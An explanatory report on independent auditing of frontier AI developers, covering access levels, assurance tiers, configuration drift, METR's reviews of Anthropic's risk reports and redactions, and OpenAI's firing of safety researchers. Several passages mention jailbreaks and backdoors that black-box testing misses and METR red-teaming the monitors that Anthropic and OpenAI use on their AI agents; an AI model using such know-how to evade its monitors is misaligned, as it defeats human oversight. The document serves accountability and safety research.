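People with access to a company's records can still miss problems in them. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that month that one of its safety classifiers had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing, even though its own staff had full access. An auditor assigned to check that each safeguard was running might have found the gap sooner, but only if they had thought to look for it.

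### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why auditors need more than a model's answers to their queries. Black-box testers have to guess which inputs matter and can miss jailbreaks and backdoors. They can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because a finding of no problems means little without that information.

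*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) supports black-box testing, but only as a minimum requirement. It argues that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, that the method works whatever is inside the model, and that it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. These are good reasons to test the live service even when the developer's documentation looks perfect. But the results cover only the requests the tester sends, and Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have affected almost none of them.

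In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google was probably right that nobody can determine a model's refusal rate by reading source code. But source code can help outsiders check a claim that nothing else has changed, because it can clearly show an edit that testing the model's answers would miss.

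Another objection is that white-box tools are immature. The AuditBench results support this, but it is mostly a reason not to expect much from access to the weights. An auditor can read a training log or a list of edits without interpretability tools, and those records are often more useful for checking an update notice.

The security objection is more serious, because an auditor with access to several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses leading AI models, disclosed on its *Updates* page that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. In a post on confidentiality, METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and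 they refer to it by a codename.

Developers can also keep the secrets on their own premises. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any computation on the weights but not copy them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest monitored company laptops, on-site work, and the "clean rooms" that companies use to examine each other's books before a merger. But the developer then owns the machines the auditor uses and could watch the tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer can't observe or influence, which attested hardware might eventually provide.

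### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They use "frontier" to mean general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Such an audit would cover a release note about refusing cyberattack requests, but probably not one about "response style".

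They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The table applies them to the invented note.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude about version 2.1 | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off | Refusals rose, and the classifier does or doesn't explain it | Anything the developer misstated or concealed | $300,000–$600,000 |
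| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff interviews | The published scores are reproducible, and the tested model is the one in service | Changes outside the sampled records; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; weights, training data and authority to examine anything | No major undisclosed training or change to the service | Compromised monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
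| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | The note is true even if the developer tried to deceive | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor can switch off the classifiers, which is very useful. If 2.1 refuses no more than 2.0 without them, the developer has almost certainly changed a filter and left the model's own behaviour much as it was. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests instead of taking the results on trust. Only the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are meant to catch a developer that is lying. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

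Auditing every update separately would be expensive at these prices and might take too long. OpenAI pointed its chat-latest alias to a new model four times in about five months of 2026. Four AAL-1 audits would have cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million by these estimates. A large developer could afford that, but some of the audits might have finished after OpenAI had replaced the model.

### When the model changes after the audit

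Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer can keep the same weights and still change the risk by relaxing a filter, adding a tool or sending some users to a different model. They call this configuration drift.

The proposed remedy is for auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the auditor would downgrade or suspend the certificate pending review. An annual or six-monthly review may be enough for governance, but each new release should trigger its own review, and software should monitor the API continuously.

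There is no agreement yet on what counts as a material change to an AI model. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to warn auditors of upcoming changes, but a developer that overlooks a side effect won't warn anyone, and the old certificate will stay in force. Cheap API tests such as logprob tracking could alert an auditor inside the company, who could then look up the cause.

### An outside test of Claude Mythos 5.1

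Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, an updated version of Mythos 5, Anthropic gave METR API access to the model for ten business days, with its reasoning visible. Anthropic also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It published a summary of its evaluation on 1 September (METR, 2026).

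METR called the assessment preliminary and based it mainly on information from Anthropic. It could say whether its few results fitted Anthropic's account of the new version, but it could not have reproduced 212 scores in ten days. Anthropic could also review and edit the text, which it published in the model's system card after METR approved the final wording.

Other engagements have been similarly short. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 with METR on 3 March 2026. METR had the unredacted report and published its review nine days later. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a one-month assessment.

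In two exercises in 2026, METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both. If a developer later said in a release note that it had fixed those weaknesses, someone would have to repeat the attacks on the new version to confirm it. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes have found safety problems in pre-release tests, and that the developers addressed these problems before launch.

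### METR's disputes with Anthropic

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that this argument relied substantially on internal evaluations, monitoring and a staff survey, none of which the public could examine.

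METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report with some of the non-public material and found the evidence inadequate because the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research in key fields. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published its original review next to an updated one.

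The next dispute was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding it up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was probably lower but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

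Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was, and only someone who had read both versions could know that. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

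METR had spent over eleven weeks on the wider investigation, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It estimated that, where tasks are well specified, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that pace wouldn't have surprised it. The scores of unreleased models were an important part of the evidence, but METR neither asked for nor received access to those models, so it had to trust that Anthropic's scores came from them.

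The public can check much less of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose where redactions mattered, and it listed which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wants Congress to see the full version.

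Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how to speed up research would be valuable to its competitors. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but the public still can't verify the answer itself.

### Who pays and who controls publication

Auditors who depend on a company for money may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the findings, and that at AAL-3 and above it should come from someone other than the company being audited. In other industries, independence rules often treat a client as a concern once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Such a threshold would be hard to apply in frontier AI, where auditors have so few potential clients.

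METR avoids most of this problem because donors fund it. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It took no payment for the Anthropic assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. But it still needs companies to give it access, and a company may not invite an evaluator back after a harsh published review, even if donors fund the evaluator.

The companies also negotiate control over what evaluators publish, and the terms varied considerably across three of METR's engagements with Anthropic in late 2026:

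| Subject | Main access | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days of API access, benchmark scores, one interview | Could review and edit; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal report only | Could redact or veto publication; redacted nothing |
| Acceleration of AI research | Over eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |

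In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose Anthropic's veto over publication in the opening lines and state that no conclusion changed during the company's review. Even an unused veto matters, because readers see only the reviews a company allowed and can't know whether it blocked a less favorable one.

Anthropic has since loosened its terms. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team access like that of its employees. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require redactions. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication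 of the risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping audits strictly separate from consulting, which matters more for a firm like Accenture than for METR.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits, and three of their paper's many authors work at METR. The classification looks fair, but the field is so small that the people who set its standards often work to them too.

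### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

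The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to limit what its staff share, even with an approved evaluator, and OpenAI may have enforced an ordinary rule. But colleagues who heard Korbak's version would probably be more careful in their next interview with an evaluator, whatever the investigation found. An employee who knows that an update notice is wrong might then not mention it unless asked.

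Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and written agreements on what auditors may examine. An agreement that also specified what employees may tell an evaluator, and in what form, would have made this dispute easier to resolve. Giving evaluators direct access to the records would also help, because they could look up a training run without asking an employee to risk their job by describing it.
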